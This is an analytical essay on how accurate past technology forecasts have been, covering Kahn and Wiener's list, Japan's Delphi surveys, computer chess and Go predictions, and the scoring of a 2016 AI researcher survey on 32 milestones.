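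Albright attributes the success of the computing forecasts to a common cause: improvements in the underlying technology made more complex uses possible. Falling costs also made it cheaper to innovate, so more people could learn the technology and contribute to it, which kept the trend going. This is plausible, but he was explaining a trend whose outcome he already knew. A forecaster in 1967 would have had to judge whether it would last another 33 years, and if it had stopped, many of the computing forecasts would have failed together. Kay, an economist who reviewed the same list, also saw electronics as the exception. He thought someone projecting the trends of 1966 would have expected too much progress in new materials, transport and drugs, and too little only in electronics.

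The wording of the forecasts may also explain part of the difference. Number 74 on the list was "pervasive business use of computers", which any kind of computer and almost any office task could satisfy. By contrast, Kay mentions a forecast of artificial moons for lighting cities, which specified an odd way to meet a need that street lamps already met. If the computing items were generally broader, they would have had a better chance even without faster progress. Albright's comparison of fields can't separate the effect of broader wording from that of faster progress.

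The overall score depends heavily on the judge. Rantanen (2007) found that about 20 of the hundred items on the list had happened by 2000, and that the other 80 either had not happened or had an unclear outcome. Albright's panel seems to have counted about twice as many as having happened. Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organization that reviewed the book's forecasts, considered Albright's method reasonable. Forecasters who score their own predictions tend to report higher figures. Andy Hinesight, a futurist's blog, gives about 67% for its author and his colleagues, and says that the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed 78% fully right and 3% wrong. These figures cover different forecasts, so generous scoring may be only part of the reason they are higher.

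A judge also has to decide whether an innovation that nobody wants counts as a hit. Kay writes that automated grocery and department stores were technically feasible but that people didn't want them, so they would be a hit only if the forecast was about feasibility rather than use.

### Expertise, method and time horizon

Studies of other collections of forecasts give similar hit rates. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions Americans made in that period with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on course to. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the particular subject was unrelated to it. Predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

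One possible explanation for the result on expertise is that most misses came from things experts know little about, such as who will pay for a project. Another is that specialists are poor judges of feasibility, as some of the scientists who doubted Watson seem to have been. Wise's comparison doesn't separate the two explanations, because it scores only whether the prediction came true.

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine attributes of a forecast and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. Forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early. Forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest, as in Albright's study, but Fye and colleagues could not explain this from their data.

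A related 2012 report, which one of the same researchers prepared for the US Department of Defense, gives more detail on method. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) recounts that methods based on quantitative trends predicted timing better than those based on opinion. Breadth may account for some of that advantage. Someone who extends a curve of computing cost is forecasting what the whole industry will achieve, whichever company or design achieves it first, whereas an expert giving an opinion is often forecasting one device.

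The 2012 report also warned against vague forecasts that have no date or measurable result. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts from government documents needed more interpretation to score than others did, but had similar success rates. This is some evidence against the idea that vague forecasts score higher because judges can read success into them, although government forecasts may differ from others in more ways than vagueness.

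### Japan's Delphi surveys

The largest collection comes from Japan, where the government has surveyed experts about future technology roughly every five years since 1971. The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) has run the surveys since the fifth. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) describes the procedure and reviews the results.

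The surveys use the Delphi method, in which a group of experts answers the same questionnaire at least twice. In Japan, committees first write a list of topics, each a sentence describing a future achievement. The respondents say how important each achievement is, when they expect it to happen and what stands in the way. In the second round they see a summary of everyone's first answers and can change their own. The official forecast is the median date, so half of the experts expect the achievement earlier and half later.

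The second round brings the answers closer together. Yokoo and Koshiba's *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight* found that the spread of dates in the tenth survey narrowed for about half of the topics, while the forecast date moved two or three years later for about a fifth. Closer agreement does not necessarily mean greater accuracy, since the experts have all seen the same summary. Early in 1997, respondents to the sixth survey forecast that livestock would be cloned from body cells in 2015. Shortly afterwards, in February, scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from such a cell. Yokoo considers this a weakness of the method, because a median hides the few respondents who see a breakthrough coming.

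Japan's first Delphi survey had 644 topics and the fifth had 1,149. For each topic, the eighth asked when the technology would exist and when society would be using it, according to NISTEP. That comes close to asking separately about feasibility and achievement. The twelfth survey, in 2024, had about 836 topics and covered the period to 2055 (NISTEP's call for respondents, 2024).

### What counts as realized

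As part of the ninth survey, twelve expert panels judged whether each topic from the first five surveys had been fully realized, partially realized or not realized by the end of 2009. A topic counted as partially realized if some of its content had come about, or if it had come about from some points of view but not others. On this basis, Yokoo gives a success rate of around 70%, counting partially realized topics as successes.

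The panels did not compare the forecast dates with the actual ones, because the actual year is often hard to determine. A topic that the experts expected in 1980 and that arrived in 2005 therefore counts as a success. Yokoo's finding that topics with early forecast dates did better is also hard to interpret for this reason. Those topics may have been easier, but they also had more time to be realized after their forecast dates.

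The choice of what to count matters even more. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) gives the results for each survey about twenty years after it took place:

| Survey | Topics | Fully realized | Partially realized | Not realized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st (1971) | 644 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 2nd (1977) | 656 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 3rd (1982) | 800 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
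| 4th (1987) | 1,071 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 5th (1992) | 1,149 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The fifth survey did slightly better than the first on the lenient count (68% against 64%) but much worse on the strict count (10% against 28%). This may be partly because later surveys had more topics in basic science, but the same pattern would appear if judges had become less willing to give a full mark.

The Japanese experts look better than Kahn and Wiener if their success rate is taken as 70%, and worse if it is taken as 10 to 28%.

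The ranking of fields also depends on whether partial successes count. Yokoo reports that health, life science, environment and security did relatively well with partial successes included, while information and communications technology had a high rate of full realization. Energy and transport did poorly. Technical problems were the most common reason for failure overall, and cost was a major one in fields that need large installations, such as energy, transport and space.

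Some of the partial successes are hard to take seriously. Thirteen topics from the fifth survey apparently came true more than five years early, but the panels marked all of them as only partially realized. They included balancing the earth's heat budget through cleaner energy and other human efforts, and explaining how thought relates to the activity of neurons. Almost any progress on such a topic would satisfy part of it, so a partial mark is little evidence that the experts foresaw anything. The panels also gave a partial mark to a practical way of making rain in a drought, although Kay, reviewing Kahn and Wiener's list, concluded that people still had no significant influence on the weather.

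A more recent assessment, which NISTEP commissioned, had a stricter standard of evidence. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023) covered the fifth to seventh surveys. The researchers made an initial judgment on each topic, then searched public sources for evidence on those that seemed to have come true. They sent experts a questionnaire about topics they couldn't judge objectively. This makes individual judgments easier to check, though someone still has to decide how much of a topic must come true for it to count as realized.

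### The same need with and without a named method

The Japanese lists sometimes include the same need in two versions, one of which specifies the technology. In 1982 the experts expected an international data network that would reach almost every country and connect directly with Japan's own by 1994, and Yokoo includes it among the realized topics. In 1992 they expected, by 2004, an international network with nearly the same reach that used ISDN, a standard for sending digital data over telephone lines. This network was never realized because another technology took its place.

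Other topics failed in the same way. A 1992 topic predicted that drivers would widely use a navigation device with a fiber-optic gyrocompass, an instrument that senses direction with light. Drivers did get navigation devices, but these relied mainly on satellites. A 1987 topic described an optical memory card for digital books, but a different technology was used instead. Yokoo writes that this reason for failure was most common in computing and communications, and that it accounted for around 30% of the unrealized topics in the fourth and fifth surveys, though the passage doesn't make clear whether that figure covers all fields or only those. Some of these topics might have been realized if they had described only the purpose.

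Solar cells are a less clear example. In 1971 the experts forecast a cell material that would convert more than 20% of sunlight into electricity, and the panels marked it as realized. The 1987 and 1992 surveys specified the same efficiency for large cells made of amorphous silicon, a cheap material without a regular crystal structure, and these were not achieved. The later topic was harder in two ways, because it named a material and also required a larger cell. The ninth survey left out the material and specified only cheap, large, thin-film cells with an efficiency of at least 20%.

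Yokoo chose these topics as illustrations, and the two versions of a need usually come from different years and different groups of experts. To measure the effect of breadth alone, researchers would have to write each topic with and without a named method, give the two versions to similar groups of experts in the same year, and later have the same judges score both. None of the studies above did this. Albright, Wise, and Fye and colleagues all used existing forecasts, and the broad ones may have differed from the narrow ones in difficulty, date or field.

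Describing only the purpose does not always help either. In the second survey, in 1977, the experts expected that by 1993 there would be a practical way to prevent cancer cells from spreading to other parts of the body. The third, fourth and fifth surveys covered effective measures of any kind against the spread, and the forecast dates in the fifth were 2007 and 2011. In the ninth survey, the forecast dates were 2023 for a preventive drug and 2032 for its general use. Researchers could have used any drug or procedure that worked, but every possible treatment depended on the same missing knowledge of how to stop the cells from spreading.

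## Chess and Go: tasks that were named in advance

An expert on question answering could be excused for not predicting Watson, because hardly anyone knew that the task would be a quiz show. In chess and Go, the task was known years in advance. By 1957 researchers were predicting that a computer would become world chess champion, forty years before one beat the champion in a match. In Go, a board game that was harder for computers, at least one specialist had put a date on superhuman play five years before it arrived. If the only difficulty were knowing which task would be chosen, forecasts about these two games should have been good. Some were, but the best-known one was wrong by thirty years.

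### Two ten-year forecasts

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written some of the first AI programs, made that forecast at a meeting on operations research in 1957. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the passage. They expected a digital computer to be the world's chess champion within ten years, "unless the rules bar it from competition". The condition was sensible, but if the chess authorities had refused to admit a machine, no one could have judged whether the forecast was right.

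Simon and Newell had little evidence for their ten-year forecast. One computer played a fair game of checkers, and several others could play rudimentary chess. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the first complete chess program to about 1957 and puts its strength at about 800 Elo, which is beginner level. An average player has a rating of about 1500 and a professional about 2200. Garry Kasparov's highest rating was 2851. To reach 2851 in ten years, programs would have had to gain about 205 points a year, and Simon and Newell had no record of past gains to show whether that was realistic.

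Simon never conceded that his chess forecast had failed. In an email exchange about where the forecast first appeared, held the year after Deep Blue's victory, he called it and three others from the same talk "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons (Rapaport and Simon, 1998). He may have been thinking of the direction of progress, because the chess forecast was wrong on any ordinary reading of "within ten years".

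The next well-known forecast was about an easier task. *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982) describes how David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, beat the AI researcher John McCarthy in a friendly game at a party in Edinburgh in August 1968. McCarthy said that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. Levy offered to bet him £500 that he was wrong, and their host, Donald Michie, took half of McCarthy's side of the bet.

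Levy won the bet. According to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*, he saw no point in playing a formal match before 1977 because no program was good enough, and in 1978 he beat CHESS 4.7, which ran on a mainframe. McCarthy was too optimistic even though he knew the field as well as anyone and the bet named an opponent who was far from being world champion. By 1973 Levy was so confident that he expected to win even if the bet ran for another ten years. That longer bet would have been closer, since programs were beating some of the top players by the late 1980s.

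By 1984 the early optimism had given way to doubt. Computer History Museum's *Endgame* describes a panel of experts at a computing conference that year who could not agree whether a computer would ever beat the best human player. By 1989 two machines from Carnegie Mellon University, Hitech and Deep Thought, had each beaten a respected grandmaster, and the champion, Kasparov, began to look beatable. IBM wanted the recognition of beating him and started its own program late that year. Its specialized chess computer, Deep Blue, beat him in May 1997, thirteen years after the panel.

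### Whether the win was visible from far off

Katja Grace, who led the forecasting group AI Impacts, says of the 1997 result that "you could have seen that coming from a long way off" because programs had improved bit by bit over decades (interview with Wiblin and Harris, 2018, *How well can we actually predict the future?*). She isn't sure how many people did see it coming.

*The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (Grace, 2015) describes about four decades in which chess programs beat better and better players, starting with beginners. Grace also cites chess in an interview with Filan, *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*, as evidence against a common belief that AI moves quickly from below human level to above it.

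The ratings support her claim that progress was gradual. The Swedish Chess Computer Association has programs play thousands of games against each other on standard hardware and publishes their Elo ratings. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* tracks the best program on that list from 1984 to 2018 and finds a roughly straight line, with no sudden gain as large as ten years of normal progress. The largest jump, in 2008, equaled about four years of normal progress. The association had switched some programs to faster computers just as a new version of the program Rybka took first place, and both changes seem to have contributed.

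That shows the trend was regular, but not that anyone could have predicted the date from it. Drawing a straight line requires two ratings. The earliest is the 800 from 1957, which AI Impacts takes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who gives no source for it. The second can be Rybka's 2902 from 2006, the first machine rating above any human's.

- Gain per year: (2902 − 800) / (2006 − 1957) = about 43 points
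- Years needed to go from 800 to Kasparov's 2851: 2051 / 43 = about 48
- Predicted date: late 2004

The line is more than seven years late, even though its second point comes from after the match and so was unavailable to any forecaster of the 1970s or 1980s. A forecaster who knew the true long-run pace of ordinary chess programs would still have missed by most of a decade, a much smaller error than Simon and Newell's thirty years.

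Much of the error probably comes from a difference in hardware. The Swedish list shows how well the best program played on an ordinary computer, whereas IBM had built a machine specifically for chess. The two rating scales may not match either, since the list's ratings come mostly from programs playing each other and Kasparov earned his against people.

### The rating in five years and the year the champion loses

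The same line does much better on a different question, the rating of the best program in 2020. Extended from 2006, it gives about 3503, and the actual figure was 3558. The forecast is 55 points too low after fourteen years, or a little over one year's progress. The error depends on the dubious rating from 1957, though. Estimates for the 1950s and 1960s commonly run from 800 to 1200, and a line that starts at 1200 gives 3388, which is 170 points too low.

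A small error in estimating a program's rating can cause a large error in the predicted date. Suppose that programs did follow the line, which puts the best program's rating at 1658 in 1977. A forecaster that year estimates the rating and draws her own line from 1957 through her estimate. The table shows the results if her estimate is correct or is off by 100 points in either direction.

| Her estimate for 1977 | Her forecast for 1982 | Her date for reaching 2851 |
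|---|---|---|
| 1558 | 1747 | early 2011 |
| 1658 | 1872 | late 2004 |
| 1758 | 1997 | late 1999 |

Her forecast of the rating in five years is off by 125 points, only slightly more than her starting estimate was. Her date for reaching the champion's level is off by five or six years. A 100-point error in 1977 also changes the slope of the line, and by the time the line reaches 2851, the error has more than doubled.

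Even a perfect rating forecast would not have given the year of the champion's defeat. On the Elo scale, a player rated *d* points below the opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)) per game, counting a draw as half. A machine 100 points below the champion has an expected score of 36% and, if no games were drawn, would have about a 13% chance of winning a six-game match. A machine 100 points above the champion would have about a 63% chance. At 43 points a year, programs take nearly five years to gain those 200 points, and the champion could lose in any of those years if somebody arranged a match. Draws are common between strong players, so the real chances would differ, but the result would still be uncertain for several years.

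Deep Blue and Kasparov were level after five games of their 1997 match, and Deep Blue won the sixth to take the match 3½–2½. If Kasparov had won that game, he would have won the match against an equally strong machine, and the year in which a computer first beat the champion in a match would have depended on whether IBM wanted to try again. AI Impacts points out that the match doesn't establish that Deep Blue was the stronger player overall.

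The best program's rating is also a broader forecasting target than it looks. Anyone can write the best program, so the forecast doesn't depend on any particular team continuing, and the rating is based on thousands of games.

By the mid-1990s little uncertainty remained. *ComputerChess History*, written before the match, describes Kasparov's defeat as inevitable but possibly still "a few years" away. By then a forecaster could compare programs directly with grandmasters and knew that IBM was funding an attempt.

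### Dated forecasts for Go

Go had fewer dated forecasts than chess, and they conflicted. *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016) collected several of them just before AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program, played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players.

Rémi Coulom, who designed the strong Go program Crazy Stone, told *Wired* magazine that a win over top players was still about a decade away. When Brundage asked Michael Bowling in early 2015, Bowling, who had developed a program that essentially solved one form of poker, predicted superhuman Go within five years. Hiroshi Yamashita made the most precise forecast. In 2011, he extended the trend in the strength of Go programs and projected that they would overtake people in four years.

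AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the three-time European champion, in 2015, winning all five formal games. It beat Lee Sedol in March 2016. Brundage counts Yamashita's forecast as one year off.

Yamashita may have been partly lucky. Go programs improved more slowly for some years after he made his forecast, and Brundage thinks anyone who redid the calculation in 2015 would probably have predicted a later date. That forecast would have been less accurate despite using more data. Brundage doubts that the date would have moved by as much as ten years, though, because programs were improving quickly again just before AlphaGo appeared.

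About a year before the win, a group of game-AI experts generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or somebody similar could speed up progress in Go, according to one of those present. This forecast came closer to identifying the real uncertainty. It was about feasibility and gave no date, because the date depended on whether a company would make the effort.

### New effort or a new method

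Brundage argues that AlphaGo looked more sudden than it was because people compared a large, expensive project with small, cheap ones. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people working on it, far more than any earlier Go program had. The largest version ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, which do many simple calculations at once. Crazy Stone, an earlier program, ran on slightly fewer than 48 ordinary processors and no graphics processors. DeepMind also trained AlphaGo on a large collection of human games from an online Go server.

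DeepMind's own tests show how much the hardware mattered. On 48 processors and one graphics processor, AlphaGo had a rating of around 2200, only slightly above Crazy Stone and its rival Zen. With more hardware, its rating rose to well over 3000. By the Elo formula, a player rated 800 points lower can expect to score about one point in a hundred games. More computers therefore raised AlphaGo from strong amateur to professional level without any change of method.

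Brundage made a forecast from the same tests, which rated AlphaGo on games in which it had two seconds per move. He extended the relation between computing power and rating to about five minutes per move, roughly what AlphaGo would have against Lee, and got about 3500, near Lee's rating. DeepMind had also been improving the program for months, so he gave it a very good chance. His task was much easier than Coulom's because he was forecasting one day ahead with data from the developers.

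The objection is that AlphaGo's method was also new. It combined two neural networks, programs that learn from examples, with an established way of searching through possible moves. One network suggested promising moves and the other judged who was winning, so the search could skip most of the possibilities. ARK Invest's *AlphaGo beating Lee Sedol* calls this a fundamentally new algorithm and estimates that it achieved in one year what would have taken ten with earlier techniques. An investment firm's chart is weak evidence for that figure, particularly if it hasn't been adjusted for hardware. But Brundage himself reports that AlphaGo's networks beat every earlier program even without the search, which extra computers alone can't explain.

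Other groups were seeing similar gains on a smaller scale. Zen had briefly reached a much higher rank in January 2016, reportedly after its developers added neural networks. A program from one or two researchers at Facebook, also based on neural networks, had climbed two or three ranks in a few months. So the new method would probably have improved Go programs within a few years without DeepMind, and DeepMind's money made it happen sooner. Running Crazy Stone or Zen on a cluster as big as AlphaGo's would help separate the effect of the method from that of the money. Brundage mentions this experiment but knew of no one who had done it.

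The two explanations overlap, because a method that gets much better with more computers gives a company a reason to buy them. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* finds that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs was growing about tenfold a year, mainly because researchers kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them.

### When a trend can be trusted

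Chess was a good case for extrapolation because the score kept its meaning for decades and many people worked on the problem at a fairly even pace. Go also had a usable score, the ranks that programs earned on a public server, but the trend reflected what small teams could do on modest hardware, so it was a poor guide to what a large company could do.

The start date of such an effort affects how big the jump looks. Brundage suggests that if DeepMind had begun ten or twenty years later with the same methods, Go programs might have gone from amateur to superhuman in one step because of better hardware. Ten or twenty years earlier, the same methods probably could not have produced a superhuman program. If nobody tries a task for a long time, it can look far off and then be achieved very quickly.

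Other games need not follow the slow pattern that Grace describes for chess. Brundage found that AI systems playing Atari video games were near human level only briefly, around 2014 and 2015, before the typical score rose well above it.

In both chess and Go, the big sponsor arrived when the task had started to look possible. IBM began its chess project after machines had beaten grandmasters, and its machine beat the world champion years before the trend for ordinary programs reached his rating. Two games are not much evidence for a rule, but if prestige generally attracts money at that stage, a forecaster who extends the trend for ordinary programs should expect her dates for famous tasks to be too late. She has no such reason to choose an earlier date for a task that carries no prestige.

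### Whether the famous failures are typical

People often cite Simon and Newell's forecast as proof that AI researchers always promise too much. In a study for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Muehlhauser (2016) checked the original sources of many early AI forecasts to see whether that reputation is fair. He focused mainly on forecasts of machines with general human-level ability, so his findings apply only indirectly to named tasks.

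He concludes that the optimism between 1956 and 1973 was real but that people now exaggerate it. One of the most quoted examples comes from a 1970 *Life* magazine article, in which the AI researcher Marvin Minsky supposedly promised a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article contains plain errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". Simon did make the chess forecast attributed to him.

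Some early researchers were optimistic about chess in particular because they believed that the principles behind great chess were also behind all intelligent thought. If they had been right, a champion program would have been the first of many achievements. Deep Blue showed that a specialized machine could win at chess without those other achievements. The belief made chess an obvious task to name, and it may also have made the predicted date less accurate, because enthusiasm about AI as a whole influenced a forecast about one game.

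Many other researchers were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within twenty years, and 42% thought it would take more than fifty. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in the early 1960s that machines smarter than people were a long way off. Most papers of the period gave no dates. Muehlhauser suspects that doubters had less reason to publish their views, which would leave optimists overrepresented in the record.

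Some forecasts about named tasks were never proved wrong because they had no deadline. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky said he would bet that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could read printed letters faster than a person if somebody programmed it properly. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

Muehlhauser also examined a collection of 65 published forecasts of human-level AI. About 70% came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. Most of the forecasts were easy for the collectors to find, and he warns against drawing strong conclusions from them.

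Nobody seems to have made even a collection of that quality for chess or Go. Brundage knew of no rigorous attempt to ask experts about the future of computer Go, and he thinks the claim that they expected to wait another decade rests on cherry-picked opinions. The view in *Wired* was Coulom's, and Bowling gave his correct prediction in answer to a question at a conference.

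## The 32 milestones in the 2016 survey of AI researchers

About two months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a team led by Katja Grace began asking AI researchers when AI would be able to do each of 32 narrow tasks, including a harder version of Go. The team fixed the list beforehand, described each task in writing and asked for probabilities, so a judge could later score the answers task by task and as a group. Nobody could properly do this with Kahn and Wiener's list or the Japanese surveys.

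For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) responded. Respondents and non-respondents were similar in seniority, gender and country of origin, but their opinions may have differed. To keep the survey short, the team asked a random subset of respondents about each task. Only 24 people answered the question about StarCraft II, a strategy game, and no task had more than 52 answers.

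The tasks covered language, games, music, mathematics and robots. Several added a condition to something machines could already do. The Go task, for example, was to beat the best players with a program trained on only as many games as they have played. The condition was added because AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, while Lee Sedol had played perhaps 50,000 in his life.

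### What "feasible" leaves out

Respondents estimated when each task would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. They were asked to ignore whether a lab would choose to.

An expert can answer that question without guessing which contest will appeal to a company's managers, because the wording removes the choice of task, one of the four conditions for a named task. It also removes most of the risk that the effort will collapse, since the lab needs less than a year. The main question left is technical, and an expert's knowledge is most useful there.

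The one-year limit makes this definition strict. IBM took about four years to build Watson, so winning at *Jeopardy!* was probably not feasible in this sense when the project began, even though the project succeeded. It became feasible only when a top lab could have finished the job within a year. A respondent who was sure a four-year project would work should have given a date near its end.

Untried tasks are hard to judge. One milestone is a robot that folds laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing store employee. If no lab has shown such a robot, labs may have been unable to build one or unwilling to spend a year on it. Another milestone is beating the best human players at new levels of Angry Birds, a game about knocking down towers with a catapult. There was an annual AI competition for the game, but top labs may have had higher priorities.

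### About nine expected, ten judged achieved

Levermore (2023), then at the think tank Rethink Priorities, scored the forecasts in February 2023 in what he calls a quickly produced blog post. He counted a task as feasible at a given date if a lab had publicly achieved it within a year after that date. About six and a half years had passed since the survey, so allowing for that extra year, he scored the forecasts for the first five and a half. He points out that this method probably undercounts feasible tasks, because labs may have achieved some privately and never attempted others.

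He used the median answers for how many years it would take each task to have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. The table gives some of them. Its fourth column assumes that the chance rises in a straight line between these points. For example, the chance for sorting lists reaches 50% at five years and 90% at ten, so it is 54% at five and a half years.

| Task | Years to 10%, 50% and 90% | Chance at 5.5 years | Verdict in February 2023 |
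|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 1, 3, 5.5 | 90% | Achieved |
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 2, 4, 6 | 80% | Not achieved |
| Learn to sort very long lists | 3, 5, 10 | 54% | Achieved |
| Fold laundry like a store employee | 2, 5.5, 10 | 50% | Not achieved |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 3, 10, 20 | 24% | Achieved |
| Transcribe speech as well as a typical person | 5, 10, 20 | 14% | Achieved |
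| Win a 5 km street race with a two-legged robot | 5, 10, 20 | 14% | Not achieved |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 15, 35, 55 | 4% | Not achieved |

Levermore judged that labs had achieved 10 of the 32 tasks, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15. He estimated by eye that the experts had expected about 9. His rough probabilities for each task add up to 9.35, and the straight-line method gives 9.2.

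That is a very close match, probably closer than the experts' skill alone would explain. If the tasks were independent, the number achieved would have a standard deviation of 2.2, so even perfectly calibrated experts would typically have missed by about two tasks. With a correlation of 0.3 between tasks, the standard deviation would be about 7, and 3 or 16 achievements would not have been very surprising.

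If labs could have done another five of the tasks but never tried, the experts were in fact too pessimistic.

Errors in different areas also canceled out. On straight-line chances, the experts expected about 1.6 successes among the six tasks of answering questions, writing prose or writing code, and labs achieved four. Among the ten tasks of playing games or controlling robots, they expected about 4.1, and labs achieved one. Levermore noticed the same pattern. Anyone looking for such groups after the event can usually find some, but large language models are an obvious common cause here because they improved performance on many writing tasks at once. If robots and game-playing programs had also done better than expected, the experts' total would have been much too low.

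### Scoring the tasks one by one

The experts' Brier score was 0.21 (lower is better). To calculate it, Levermore rounded each forecast down to the nearest stated probability, or up to 10% if the experts had put the chance below that. This left 24 tasks at 10%, seven at 50% and one at 90%. The squared gaps are:

- One task at 90%, achieved: 0.01
- Seven tasks at 50%, whether achieved or not: 7 × 0.25 = 1.75
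- Six tasks at 10%, achieved: 6 × 0.81 = 4.86
- Eighteen tasks at 10%, not achieved: 18 × 0.01 = 0.18

The total is 6.80, and dividing by 32 gives 0.2125.

Suppose a forecaster knew only that the experts expected 9.35 successes. She could give every task the same chance, 9.35 / 32, or about 29%. Her score would be (10 × 0.71² + 22 × 0.29²) / 32, or 0.215, almost the same as theirs. So estimating each task separately improved the experts' score very little compared with using their average for every task.

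Coarse rounding, which counts both a task at 49% and a task at 11% as 10%, does not explain this result. With straight-line interpolation instead, the experts score 0.216, while giving every task their average chance scores 0.215.

They may still have known something about which tasks would come first. To test this, Levermore shuffled the forecasts at random among the tasks, so that the Angry Birds forecast might end up attached to laundry, and got a much worse score of 0.31. He did this only once. The average over all possible shuffles can be calculated directly. It is the average squared forecast, plus the share of tasks achieved, minus twice the average forecast times that share:

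0.0875 + 0.3125 − 2 × 0.2125 × 0.3125 = 0.267

So his shuffle was unlucky, and about one in six would score that badly. The experts beat the average shuffle, but about one shuffle in nine would do at least as well as they did. That is some, though not strong, evidence that they knew something about the order. On straight-line chances, they had given the ten achieved tasks an average of 37% and the other 22 an average of 25%.

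The experts could be partly right about the order of the tasks and still do no better than a flat 29% forecast for every task, because they were too confident about some of them. A forecast far from the average lowers the score if it is right and raises it if it is wrong. Putting poker at 90% lowered their score, but putting Angry Birds at 80% raised it as much as giving only 20% to a task that labs achieved.

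With only 32 tasks, one verdict can determine which forecast scores better. If a judge decided that Angry Birds had been feasible, the experts' straight-line score would improve to 0.198 and the flat forecast's score would worsen to 0.229. If the judge instead decided that no program could have won the World Series of Poker, the experts would score 0.241 and the flat forecast 0.202.

The experts' answers were also less detailed than three numbers per task suggest. For fifteen of the 32 tasks, the median date for an even chance was exactly ten years away. Thirteen of those also had the same date for a 10% chance, so they had identical chances at five and a half years. They included the street race, a hit song and transcription, which have little in common, so the experts probably chose ten years because it was a convenient answer.

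Levermore also tested whether the experts' dates were generally too early or too late. He calculates that their score would have been 0.27 if every predicted wait had been 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if every wait had been 1.5 times shorter. He takes this as mild support for the experts' dates. The support is weaker with straight-line chances, where the two scores are about 0.23 and 0.25, not much worse than the actual 0.216.

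Experts who forecast these milestones well would not necessarily forecast bigger questions well. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, points out that experts have no track record of predicting AI with general human-level ability. Their record on the milestones can serve as a substitute, but Levermore found no evidence either way on whether people who forecast well over a few years also do so over decades.

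### Sorting, code and transcription

Three of the ten tasks marked as achieved show how much depends on the judge.

The full description of the sorting task requires a system to learn to sort lists of numbers much longer than any in its training data, without being given the form of the solution. Grace and colleagues mention a system that had learned to do this from step-by-step records of a sorting program at work, which they thought revealed much of the solution. A strict judge would therefore want a system that saw only lists before and after sorting and learned a method that worked on much longer lists. A lenient judge might accept a language model that writes and runs a sorting program, though such a model has probably read thousands of them. The description of the Python task also distinguishes writing code that sorts a list from being able to sort one, so the survey's designers evidently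 intended the two tasks to test different abilities.

The Python task requires a system to write concise, efficient and readable code for a simple algorithm such as quicksort, a standard sorting method. The system gets only a definition of a sorted list and several examples of lists at different stages of a quicksort. Levermore's table shortens this to "Write good Python code", which many people would have said chatbots could do by February 2023. Whether they met the original description depends on what "only" covers. If it covers training too, a model that learned from public code had far more help than the task allows. If it covers just the request, the judge has to check that the model can recognize the method from the examples without being told its name.

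This resembles the Japanese topics that specified a technology as well as a purpose. The description seems to be written for a system that works out an algorithm from a few examples. Language models came to produce readable code by a different method, so a judge has to decide whether working from examples was part of the task.

The transcription milestone leaves no dispute about method, but its standard is vague. The system must transcribe speech "with a variety of accents in a noisy environment" as well as a typical human can, but which accents, how much noise and who is typical are left undefined. A system could make fewer mistakes than most people on average and still do worse on a strong regional accent in a crowded bar. One judge would count the milestone as achieved, while another would wait until the system matched people on every accent. Naming a set of recordings and having ordinary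 people transcribe them too could have avoided the problem.

If a stricter judge changed all three verdicts to "not achieved", the total would fall from ten to seven, further from the experts' 9.35. But the experts' Brier score, on the original rounding, would improve from 0.21 to 0.16, because they had thought the Python and transcription tasks unlikely to be feasible by then.

A more generous judge might instead have accepted two language tasks that Levermore marked as not achieved. One is translating most kinds of text in most popular languages about as well as a fluent but unskilled bilingual person. The other is writing a high-school history essay that gets a high grade and passes plagiarism detectors. The verdict on the essay may depend on whether the detectors look only for copied text or also for signs of machine writing. Counting both tasks as achieved, with the other verdicts unchanged,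 would bring the total to 12 and the score to 0.26.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

All these scores use answers to only one of two forms of the question. Some respondents gave the number of years until a task had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being feasible. Others gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 or 50 years. Both kinds of answer are points on the same curve of probability over time, so consistent respondents would give matching answers.

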